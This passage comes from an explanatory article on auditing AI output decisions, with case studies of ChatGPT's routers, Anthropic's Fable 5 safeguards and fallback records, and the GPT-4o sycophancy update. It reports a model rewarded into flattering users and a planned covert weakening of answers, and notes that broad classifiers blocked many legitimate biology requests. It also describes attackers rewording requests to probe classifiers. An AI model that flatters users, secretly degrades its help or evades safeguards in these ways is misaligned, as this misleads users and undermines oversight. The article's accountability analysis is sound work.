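# Auditable output decisions: how an AI system's choice of format, style and content can be traced and explained

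## How an AI system arrives at an output, and what an audit needs to know

An output decision is any choice an AI system makes that affects the format, style or content of what a user receives. Format is the shape of an answer, such as a paragraph, a table or a form with fixed fields. Style is its tone and length, and content is what it claims. A large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT and most other current assistants, makes many such choices in a single reply, and the software around it makes others. The choices are auditable if someone who had no part in them can later establish what the system chose, on what basis, and who configured it to choose that way.

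*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) observes that after an error, an organisation often cannot reconstruct which version of a model was live, who approved its release or why somebody changed it. Two kinds of record help. A decision trace covers one request and lists each output decision, the rule or score behind it, the evidence used and the outcome. An audit trail runs for as long as the system does and links those traces to model versions, configuration changes and the people who approved them.

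Ojewale and colleagues imagine a retail bank that launches an assistant to answer mortgage questions, while human loan officers keep the authority to lend. The bank buys a model from a provider, trains it further on old customer-service transcripts and its own mortgage policies, and connects it to the product catalogue. A customer of such a bank might type, "Is there a fee if I repay my mortgage early?"

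### From the question to the screen

The request may first reach a router, which decides which model, or which mode of a model, handles it. A short factual question could go to a small, quick model and a question about restructuring a debt to a slower one. A request can also change models after a refusal. Anthropic's *Migration guide*, for developers who build on its Claude models, describes a trial feature that automatically re-runs a refused request on another model, known as a fallback. Models differ in what they know and how they write, so routing affects both content and style, and the customer usually cannot notice it.

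Before the model receives the customer's ten words, software puts the bank's instructions, called the system prompt, in front of them and adds any passages returned by a search of the product catalogue. Much of the answer's content depends on this step. If the search returns the page on variable-rate mortgages and the customer has a fixed-rate deal, the answer will probably be wrong even if the later stages work well. The system prompt also shapes style ("be brief and reassuring") and may ask for a particular format.

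The model then writes its output in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. According to a University of New Mexico teaching page, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step, then draws one from that distribution. This draw is called sampling. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process, so every token depends on the ones before it.

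Temperature is a number that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. The model first gives each token *i* a raw score *z*, and the software divides every score by the temperature *T* before turning the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The database company Neo4j works this through for three candidate words. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At 0.5, the most likely word rises to 86.7% and the least likely falls to 1.6%; at 2, they are 50.6% and 18.6%. Temperature changes the words' probabilities but not their ranking. It can change the content of an answer as well as its style, though developers tend to treat it as a style control, set low for precision and high for creativity. Suppose the three candidates for the first word of the bank's answer were "No", "Usually" and "Yes", with the same scores. The customer would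 then read "Yes" about once in eleven tries at a temperature of 1, once in sixty at 0.5 and almost once in five at 2. The probabilities should be far more lopsided when the model has been given the right catalogue page, but the mechanism is the same.

Operators cannot always set the temperature. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

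In constrained decoding, software enforces a required format inside this loop by ruling out, at each step, every token that would break it. If the bank's app expects a field called "fee applies" that holds either "true" or "false", the model can produce nothing else there. This can also affect content. A customer whose charge ends with the fixed term next March needs the answer "it depends on the date", which the field can't hold.

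Some systems generate several complete answers and keep one. A component called the selector picks it, often using a reward model, a second model trained to score answers by how much people would prefer them. One candidate might state the charge in a single line, another might explain it over three paragraphs, and a third might get it wrong. In this case the selector determines the answer's style and sometimes its content, and the customer never sees the rejected versions.

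A release check is the last test an answer must pass before the user sees it. In Ojewale and colleagues' scenario, the bank sets policies that block clearly inappropriate text. A stricter bank might compare any fee in the answer with the catalogue. If an answer fails, the check may replace it entirely with a standard refusal.

Display comes last and mostly concerns format, such as bullet points, links and whether the customer sees the source page. It also determines how much of the model's reasoning anyone can read. Many current models write intermediate reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the field for that reasoning is empty unless the developer asks for summaries. A bank that never changed the default setting would have nothing in that field to log.

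### What happened, whether it would happen again, and why

Suppose the assistant told the customer, who has a fixed-rate mortgage, "No, you can repay at any time without a charge", and the customer later received a bill for 2% of the balance. An auditor can ask what happened, whether it would happen again, and why, and each question needs a different kind of evidence.

The decision trace is enough for the auditor to establish what happened. It shows which model answered, which system prompt it was given, that the catalogue search returned a passage on variable-rate mortgages followed by one on fixed-rate mortgages, and that the release check approved the text.

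To find out whether the error would happen again, an auditor has to replay the decision, which means running it again from its recorded inputs to see whether the result is the same. Some stages replay exactly, such as a release check that compares the answer with a fixed list of forbidden phrases. Generation may not, because sampling is random by design and some randomness remains even when the operator tries to switch it off. Anthropic warns developers that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of 0. If the replay yields the correct answer, the auditor still does not know whether the original error was due to chance or to an input missing from the record.

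Even a perfect trace and a successful replay don't show why the model produced the output. At least four explanations fit the bank's record. The model may have relied on the variable-rate passage because it came first. The old transcripts may have come mostly from variable-rate customers. The instruction to be reassuring may have made the model more likely to start with "No". Or an unlikely token may have come up by chance. Each of these explanations is plausible, but an explanation is faithful only if the factors in it actually produced the output. To choose between them, an investigator has to change one thing at a time, for instance by swapping the two passages and running the request many times.

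Ojewale and colleagues concede that the audit trails they propose give traceability "but not causal explanation". In their scenario, a bank with a complete trail must still analyse logs and interview staff to learn why one customer received unsuitable advice. But the bank does not have to piece together versions, settings and approvals from memory and old emails. This matters because an investigator who does not know which system prompt was live cannot test the four accounts.

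NIST, the American standards institute, makes similar distinctions. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, transparency corresponds to "what happened" in a system, explainability to "how" it made a decision, and interpretability to "why", including what the decision means to the user. The scheme has no counterpart to replay. This omission matters little for a traditional scoring model, which always gives the same application the same score, but it matters much more for a system that samples its answers.

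### Process-based and outcome-based explanations

*What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws a different distinction. Process-based explanations demonstrate good governance across the design and use of a system, while outcome-based explanations clarify the result of one particular decision in plain language. For the bank, a process-based explanation would cover who approved the assistant, how the team tested it on questions about fees and who is accountable for it now. An outcome-based explanation would cover why the assistant told this customer that there was no charge.

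The ICO applies the division to six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. A trace supplies more of what is needed for some types than for others. An outcome-based data explanation states which input data the system used for a specific decision and where the data came from, and the bank can take most of that from its trace. An outcome-based rationale explanation has to show how the model's components turned inputs into an output and which features significantly influenced the result, and a trace does not contain that information. According to the ICO, responsibility explanations are strictly speaking entirely process-based, although the customer should still learn how to ask for a human review.

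The ICO wrote this guidance, *Explaining AI in practice*, with The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The guidance states that it sets out good practice and is not a statutory code. It concerns decisions about individuals, such as a loan refusal, whereas the early-repayment question is only a request for information. The distinction still applies well enough to that question, but any legal duties may not.

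*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), from the American law firm Debevoise, argues that a company can document the process, the choice of model and much of the data behind an AI decision, but that nobody can fully explain the model's inner workings. The same, it says, holds for people. A loan officer who refuses a mortgage cannot list every factor in the decision with its exact weight. On this view, the refused applicant needs the main reasons, so that she can correct errors or improve her next application.

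The comparison with people is partly fair, but it relies on an example in which the machine can identify the two factors that weighed most. The same lawyers say that a language model asked for its reasons will almost certainly give an inaccurate answer. If they are right, the bank lacks the main reasons and must get them from somewhere other than the model's answer.

### Reviewability

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) applies an approach from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies, to automated systems. English administrative law imposes no general duty to give reasons. A court reviewing a decision generally examines whether the process was proper, not whether the outcome was right. For example, it considers whether the decision-maker took into account all the relevant information and no irrelevant information, and avoided the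 appearance of bias. The paper calls its version of this approach reviewability. An automated decision-making process is reviewable if the people who run it keep the technical and organisational records that others need to assess it, from the decision to commission the system to any later investigation. The paper divides the process into four stages (commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation) and twelve steps.

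They want organisations to keep records that are accurate, proportionate, relevant to the people who will request them, and comprehensible to the people who must read them. Recording everything gives reviewers too much to read and exposes personal data, while gaps in the record can mislead reviewers about where the fault lies.

Cobbe and colleagues also insist that records of use show what actually occurred, because practice drifts from specification. For example, OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7* (2026) describes a recent change to the Claude models. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models, and it now ignores temperature settings for Claude Opus 4.7. A bank that logged only the requests it sent might hold thousands of entries reading "temperature 0.2", a setting that had no effect.

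The 2021 framework dealt with machine-learning models that make decisions about people, and it predates today's AI assistants. Ojewale and colleagues apply much the same thinking to language models. They treat system prompts, search indexes and safety policies as versioned items, with a date and an author for every change, and they record approvals and exemptions in the same log as technical events.

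### What the user, the operator and the outside auditor need

The customer with the unexpected bill needs to know why the assistant said what it did, which information about her mortgage it used, and whom to ask for a correction. A list of probabilities would be little help to her. The ICO's draft guidance tells organisations to avoid "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms or how code works", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026).

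To find and repair the fault, the bank, as operator, needs to know the model version, system prompt and sampling settings at the time, the share of customers who had access to that version, and any emergency fix and who authorised it. It also has to find out whether other customers received the same wrong answer.

An outside auditor needs most of this information and a reason to trust it, since the bank wrote the record and has an interest in what it shows. This is the reason for demanding a tamper-evident log, in which anyone can detect a later change to an entry. Access is harder to arrange, because the bank bought its model and the provider holds some of the evidence. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that providers who will not share raw logs could publish signed references and summaries for auditors to check. Even these may not be enough to explain why the model produced an output. *Tracing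 the Data Trail*, a survey of traceability in language models (2026), identifies limited access to models' architectures and parameters as an obstacle to tracing how they work inside. Auditors can examine more of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, so a bank's choice of supplier partly determines what its auditors can find out.

Records and checks of this kind reduce flexibility and take time. A bank that wants to replay old answers has to keep old model versions and system prompts available, which makes quick changes harder, and a fixed format rules out answers that do not fit it. Users notice the delay mainly as time to first token, the wait between a request and the first piece of the answer shown. Software can write many log entries in the background, but if it has to check the complete answer before release, users see nothing until the model has finished writing.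 Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead of their logging software as modest but give no measurement of the delay.

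## Which model answered: ChatGPT's router and Claude's fallback

Until August 2025, ChatGPT users picked a model from a menu. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, then released GPT-5 with a router that made most of those choices for them. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the old menu a "very confusing mess". The router replaced the menu, but users could no longer easily tell which model had written their answer.

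Ten months later, Anthropic planned to have its new model, Claude Fable 5, give deliberately weaker answers to certain requests without telling the user. The company dropped the plan within two days of the model's release. Fable's other safeguards send blocked requests to a second model, and developers can trace the switch in a machine-readable record.

### What the GPT-5 router decided

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a fast model answered most questions and a slower reasoning model took the harder ones. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, a mini version of each model handled the remaining queries.

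OpenAI kept training the router on signals from real use, including when users switched models, how often they preferred one response to another, and measured correctness. Such a router may send the same question to one model in August and another in October, so an auditor would need the router as it stood on the day to replay the decision. Outsiders had no way to do this. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, lists the router's architecture among the details OpenAI did not disclose.

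The choice of model affected what users learned. OpenAI tested its models without web access on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. The full reasoning model got 55% right, the fast model 46% and the mini reasoning model 22%. The mini model gave fewer wrong answers than the full one (26% against 40%), so it probably declined to answer much more often. Users who reached the limit would have noticed the assistant answering fewer of their questions.

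Users began complaining within days. Some suspected that OpenAI was steering expensive requests to cheaper models, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, and at launch the company had sharply cut the number of reasoning requests that paying customers could make. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign whose laboratory studies routing, told Goldman he believed that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and that small contradictions appeared when the system joined the results, but he could not confirm this.

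Altman's figures weaken the suspicion about cost. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, he said shortly after the launch that the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. If so, many people got a stronger model than they would have picked. But these are the company's totals, and nobody could use them to check whether the router had sent a particular question to the cheaper model.

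On 12 August, five days after the launch, OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and restored GPT-4o, an older model that many had missed, for paying customers. It also added a label that showed which model had written an answer when the user hovered over the Regenerate button below it. This gave users one part of a decision trace, the router's choice of model, but not the reason for that choice.

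### Routing of emotional conversations

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a second use for the router. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained it in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces and dates to 28 September. When a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics, the system might switch mid-conversation to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle such topics with extra care. It decided message by message, and each switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

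Naming the model only when a user asks helps users who already suspect a switch. They have to ask at the right moment, because the next message may go to a different model. They then learn the model's name, but not what in their message led to the change.

In the pseudonymous report *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user called Lex (2025) tried to work out what triggered the rerouting by examining 48 interactions and the technical data that accompanied the answers. One field showed that an automatic switcher was active, another showed that the switcher had determined the choice of model, and a third, `model_slug`, named the model that responded. In the rerouted cases, that model was gpt-5-chat-safety, which Lex had not found in any OpenAI documentation.

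The prompt "Distil that last reply for me" went to gpt-5, the model the user had selected, but "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to gpt-5-chat-safety. Nexus was the user's name for the assistant. Lex concluded that the system was reacting to warmth and personal address, although OpenAI had mentioned only "acute distress" in a blog post of 2 September.

This is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. All 48 interactions came from one user, and Lex sorted them with help from another AI model, DeepSeek V3.1. The pair changes both the praise and the name, and Lex reports no repeated runs and no test of whether earlier messages in the chat made the difference. The `model_slug` field is stronger evidence because it shows directly that a model other than the selected one replied, though it doesn't show why. If OpenAI had attached a reason code to each switch, anyone with enough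 exported chats could have counted how many fell under "distress" and how many under something milder.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, on 3 October and found that it now handled such conversations as well as the reasoning model did. The router then began sending them to GPT-5 Instant instead because it was faster. Two chats a week apart could therefore both have gone through "safety routing" but reached different kinds of model, so a trace needs to include the router's configuration as well as whether a switch occurred.

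### The December rollback

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, to the reasoning model. They got GPT-5.2 Instant by default but could still select the reasoning model themselves. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT release notes* that it made the change "to maximize choice".

Reporters gave other reasons. The Decoder, drawing on an investigation by WIRED, cited an unnamed source who said that the router had reduced the number of daily active users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question. It also pointed to cost, as did Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. OpenAI told WIRED that, judging by feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat. The claim about lost users rests on that one source, and the cost motive is the outlets' inference. The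 inference is reasonable given Altman's August figures, since a rise from under 1% to 7% means that free users' use of the expensive models had grown more than sevenfold.

The change also ended the routing of distressed users in these two groups. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests. The practical loss may have been smaller than it sounds, since the router had been sending such conversations to a fast model since October.

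Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. In March 2026 OpenAI moved it from the main menu to a settings panel, as an option called "Auto-switch to Thinking", and still offered that option with the GPT-5.5 models later in the year.

An error from the same winter shows how little an auditor can learn from a correct model name. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at its "Standard" and "Light" settings, because users preferred faster replies. By mistake it also shortened the time at the "Extended" setting, which people choose when they want more thought. OpenAI corrected this on 4 February. For more than three weeks, users of that setting got less reasoning than they had asked for, even though a label with the model's name would have been accurate. OpenAI published the dates, so an auditor can now place any answer before, during or after the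 mistake.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and suspected hacking

In February 2026 OpenAI applied rerouting to cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety* describes automated classifiers that look for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and warned that it might occasionally reroute legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

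The rerouting began before most users could see a notice of it. At first only the newest test version of the Codex command-line tool showed one, and OpenAI promised to add notices to its other programs within days. The API request logs, which record calls to OpenAI's programming interface, also included the name of the responding model. A developer whose program showed no notice had to compare the model listed there with the model requested.

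Most of these checks applied to accounts, though OpenAI said it planned to move to checks on individual requests. Until it did, an auditor might have found nothing suspicious in a rerouted request, because earlier activity on the account could have triggered the rerouting. Affected users could regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity and report mistakes through a feedback command.

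### The safeguard that Fable's users would not have seen

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with visible safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Classifiers checked each request, and if one blocked it, the system could pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and notify the user. Fable 5's 319-page system card described another safeguard that worked differently. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the passage.

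The safeguard covered "frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Anthropic argued that recent models could speed up their own development. It added that its terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, and that a technical barrier would avoid helping those most willing to ignore them. Fable would answer these requests itself, but less well, instead of falling back to another model, and the intervention would "not be visible to the user".

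Anthropic named three methods:

- Prompt modification, in which software changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it writes, to push it towards or away from some behaviour.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of parameters and leaves the rest of the model alone.

All three would have kept the same model name on the response. A customer's log would have listed Fable 5 as both the model requested and the model that replied. Those entries would have been accurate, but they wouldn't have helped an investigator find out why the advice was poor. In the ChatGPT and Codex cases, by contrast, the logged name changed when the model did.

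Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of them. Large research customers presumably send far more requests than average, which would lower the share, but Anthropic did not publish the data needed to calculate it.

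Objections came quickly, some of them about the secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects several. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, wrote that losing access "in an under the table fashion" was appalling. Critics generally held that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell her that it won't. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

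Others objected to the restriction itself, whether or not it was hidden. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's, which would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress, and gave AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease as examples. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the policy strengthened the case of those who regard AI safety as a cover for monopoly.

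Anthropic kept the restriction but agreed to stop hiding it. It apologised and told Fortune and WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice each time, as in biology and cybersecurity.

### The dispute over visible and hidden safeguards

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's apology for keeping a safeguard secret, in which the company also gave its engineering reasons. Anthropic argued that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which let the company ship quickly "with very few false positives", meaning harmless requests that set off the classifier.

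If a notice appears when a fallback model answers, an attacker can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. To withstand this, the developer has to make the classifier flag far more than the dangerous requests, so it also catches harmless ones that resemble them. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge from the quality of the answer whether the fallback model wrote it, and a poor answer may have an ordinary cause.

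But an honest user is in the same position as the attacker. A researcher who received bad advice because of a false positive would have blamed the model or herself, and would have had nothing to report. Anthropic depends on reports of false positives to refine its classifiers. Only Anthropic could therefore check its claim that there were very few, and it would have had to do so without complaints from the people affected.

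Anthropic's other safeguards also weaken the argument. Anthropic considered misuse in biology potentially catastrophic and expected capable attackers there, but had still chosen a visible fallback for it. It is hard to see why visibility would then have been too dangerous for questions about training software. Anthropic gave speed of release as its reason, and conceded that users "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why". Willison welcomed the change but thought it would have been much better to drop the whole category of refusals.

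Visibility did have the drawback that Anthropic had predicted. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the new classifiers. The biology safeguard gives an idea of the scale. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because, as it explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules defining what the classifier should catch, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. On 7 August it announced that biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its own testing.

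So the classifier initially caught many requests that weren't dangerous, and two months of work greatly reduced that number. Anthropic also wrote that the new classifier still generally catches harmful content and "dual-use" biology research, which could be used for good or harm, but it didn't say how often.

### The record of a fallback, field by field

Developers who use Claude through its programming interface (API) get a structured record with every response. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains how to read it. Bricken and colleagues wrote the guide for the June launch, when the classifiers with visible effects covered cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

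`stop_reason` is the field to check first, because it gives the reason the response ended. After a block, it is set to "refusal". The API still returns status code 200, which most software treats as success, so a program that watches only for errors will miss the block. `stop_reason` is also "refusal" when the model itself declines a request, without any classifier.

The `stop_details` field distinguishes those two cases. Its `category` entry serves as a reason code, with the value "cyber", "bio" or "reasoning_extraction" depending on which classifier fired, and is accompanied by a one-sentence explanation. The whole field can be empty, and Bricken and colleagues tell developers to treat that as a generic refusal. If the developer had set up a fallback but the second model was overloaded or over its rate limit, an extra entry gives a recommended model to try directly.

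When the second model takes over, the fallback block appears in the content of the response and names the model that stopped and the model that continued. If a classifier fires partway through an answer, the API keeps the text already sent, inserts the block at the break, and lets Opus 4.8 continue from there. But if a classifier blocks a streamed request before any text has appeared, the developer's program receives no fallback block, and the answer starts with Opus 4.8.

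`usage.iterations` lists every attempt, with the model's name and the number of tokens it read and wrote. In the guide's example, Fable 5 read 408 tokens and wrote none, which shows that it was blocked before it produced any output. Opus 4.8 then read 412 tokens and wrote 264. The entry for this second attempt has the type "fallback_message". Bricken and colleagues call the list the reliable way to tell whether a fallback model answered. A separate `model` field names only the model that eventually answered, so statistics based on the model the developer requested will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs.

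The list matters most in long conversations. After one block, the API sends later turns straight to Opus 4.8, since the blocked request is still in the conversation and would set off the classifier again. Bricken and colleagues call these turns "sticky-served". They contain no fallback block, because that block marks a switch between models and Fable never starts on these turns. If a classifier blocks the third turn of a fifty-turn conversation, Opus 4.8 answers 48 turns, but only one of them contains a fallback block. An auditor who counted blocks would conclude that Fable had written 49 of the 50 answers, when it had written two. The decision trace for each later turn therefore needs a link to the blocked turn, because that block is the reason Opus 4.8 answered.

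Developers also have to log what they asked for, because no account-wide switch turns the fallback on and they must include it in every request. Retry buttons often build their own requests and may leave it out. A customer could then get an answer from Opus 4.8 when she sends a question and a refusal when she presses "retry". A developer may also give the fallback model different settings, such as a longer limit on its answers or no reasoning step, which would change the style of the reply for a reason unrelated to the model.

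An investigator would want the classifier's score, threshold and version number, and the passage that triggered it, but these fields include none of them. The category can be missing too. In the guide's example of a successful fallback, `stop_details` is empty, so the developer can see that Opus 4.8 took over but not whether the cause was biology or cybersecurity. In its June apology, Anthropic promised to add reasons for refusals to this kind of fallback within days.

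Not knowing which passage triggered the fallback is a practical problem because the user may not have written it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for the newer models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the classifiers read everything the model reads, including memory, files, search results and content from connected services. A pharmacist who asks for a summary of a document could trigger a fallback with a paragraph on page 60 that she has never seen. The missing version number would matter to anyone replaying an old request, since the July and September versions of the biology classifier differ in what they flag.

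Anthropic's argument about probing is stronger for the score than for the notice. An attacker could use a published score to tell whether each rewording had come closer to the boundary, which is far more useful than a yes or no. This is a good reason not to send the score to every user, but a company could still store it and show it to an auditor in confidence.

### How both products stood in October 2026

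ChatGPT has largely gone back to letting users choose how much the model thinks. With GPT-6, which began to reach paying users on 7 October, they do this with a slider, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Automatic extra thinking is still available as a setting in the Business plan. Free and Go users have a "Think" button for harder questions.

ChatGPT still switches models automatically in some cases. When a user reaches a reasoning limit, it may continue with another available model, and on the $200 plan it moves from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking. In April and July 2026, OpenAI introduced fallback models for people who had used up their allowance of the standard model, and it left both out of the menu. Since April, ChatGPT has also offered "Fast answers" to common factual questions when it has a high-confidence answer ready. These answers don't draw on the user's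 earlier chats, and users can turn the feature off.

The new release, GPT-6, automatically chooses whether to reply in plain text or with diagrams, comparisons and small interactive tools such as calculators. Users can reduce the visual elements in the settings but cannot switch to text only. GPT-6 can also start answering while it is still thinking, which should reduce the delay that reportedly led to the old router's removal.

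Since May 2026, an icon below each ChatGPT response has listed saved memories, past chats and custom instructions that shaped the response. OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor.

Anthropic's current arrangement differs by model and by subject.

| Classifier | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | May fall back to Opus 4.8 | May fall back to Opus 4.8 |
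| Biology | No fallback; safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Frontier LLM development | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

The category that Anthropic had planned to handle in secret is now listed with the others. Claude's apps notify the user when the model changes and label the response with the name of the model that answered. The weaker model then stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. Switching is on by default. If a user turns off "Switch models when a message is flagged", the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or choose to send it to a less capable model. In the API, switching is off by default, and developers receive a refusal until they configure a fallback.

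Anthropic also makes probing its classifiers more expensive, without hiding anything. When it launched Fable 5, it did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model had written anything. For Opus 5 and 5.5, it does charge for these requests if the block came from the classifier for biology, frontier LLM development or extraction of the model's reasoning, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". Anthropic chose these categories because they have its lowest false positive rates, but users whose requests are wrongly blocked, such as the pharmacist, are still charged.

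## Why the tone changed: GPT-4o in April 2025 and Grok in May and July 2025

An assistant's style can change while its model name stays the same. In April 2025, ChatGPT users found that GPT-4o had begun to praise almost anything they wrote. In May, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about unrelated subjects, and in July it praised Hitler. OpenAI traced its problem to a change in training. xAI traced both of Grok's problems to the system prompt, which its engineers could read, compare with earlier versions and analyze line by line.

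### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company makes each update by training a base model further. It first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and software rates them on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training makes highly rated answers more likely, so the result depends on how much weight each signal is given.

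For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI did not publish the real weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. A user presents a weak business plan, and the primary signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score them at 0.3 and 0.9. If the ratings carry 30% of the weight and the primary signal carries the rest, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.65, although nobody has decided that flattery is good. OpenAI believes that its changes weakened the primary signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

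OpenAI was less certain how much each change contributed. The update also covered memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" once they were combined. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had given a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Tests before release gave conflicting results. Offline evaluations, which run a model on stored questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, said it "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that measured it. The company gave more weight to the users' response and launched the new version.

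In hindsight, the A/B test was poor evidence on this point because one of its measures was the share of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data OpenAI had just added to training. A model trained partly to win approval should do well on a test that measures approval, even if its answers haven't improved. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on users' ratings or on questions prepared in advance.

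OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release procedure so that behaviour problems, including problems with personality, can block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. It also admitted that it had not announced the April update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little detail. It promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

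### A plausible line in the prompt

The Sunday fix led outsiders to the wrong cause. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. OpenAI did not publish its prompts, but someone had extracted the text before and after the fix. Willison (2025) compared the two versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe", while the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

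OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the vibe did not cause the change in tone, and other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The new wording was a stopgap while the company restored the old model. An instruction can suppress a behavior that came from training, so stopping the behavior by changing the prompt doesn't prove that the prompt caused it.

A complete decision trace would not have explained the change in tone either. For one fawning reply from 26 April, the trace would include the model version, the system prompt, the user's message, any stored memories and the sampling settings. It would not include the thumbs-up signal, which acted during training, before the conversation took place. That signal slightly changed a great many weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and nobody can identify a single weight as the source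 of the flattery.

One fawning reply is also weak evidence that anything had changed. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, and the earlier version presumably flattered people now and then. To see a difference, the auditor has to send the same few hundred messages to both versions and count the flattering replies. A clear gap would show that the update changed the tone, but not which part of the update was responsible. To find that out, OpenAI would have to train further versions, one without the ratings, one without the memory changes and one without the fresher data, but it reported no such experiment.

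### How OpenAI traced the goblins

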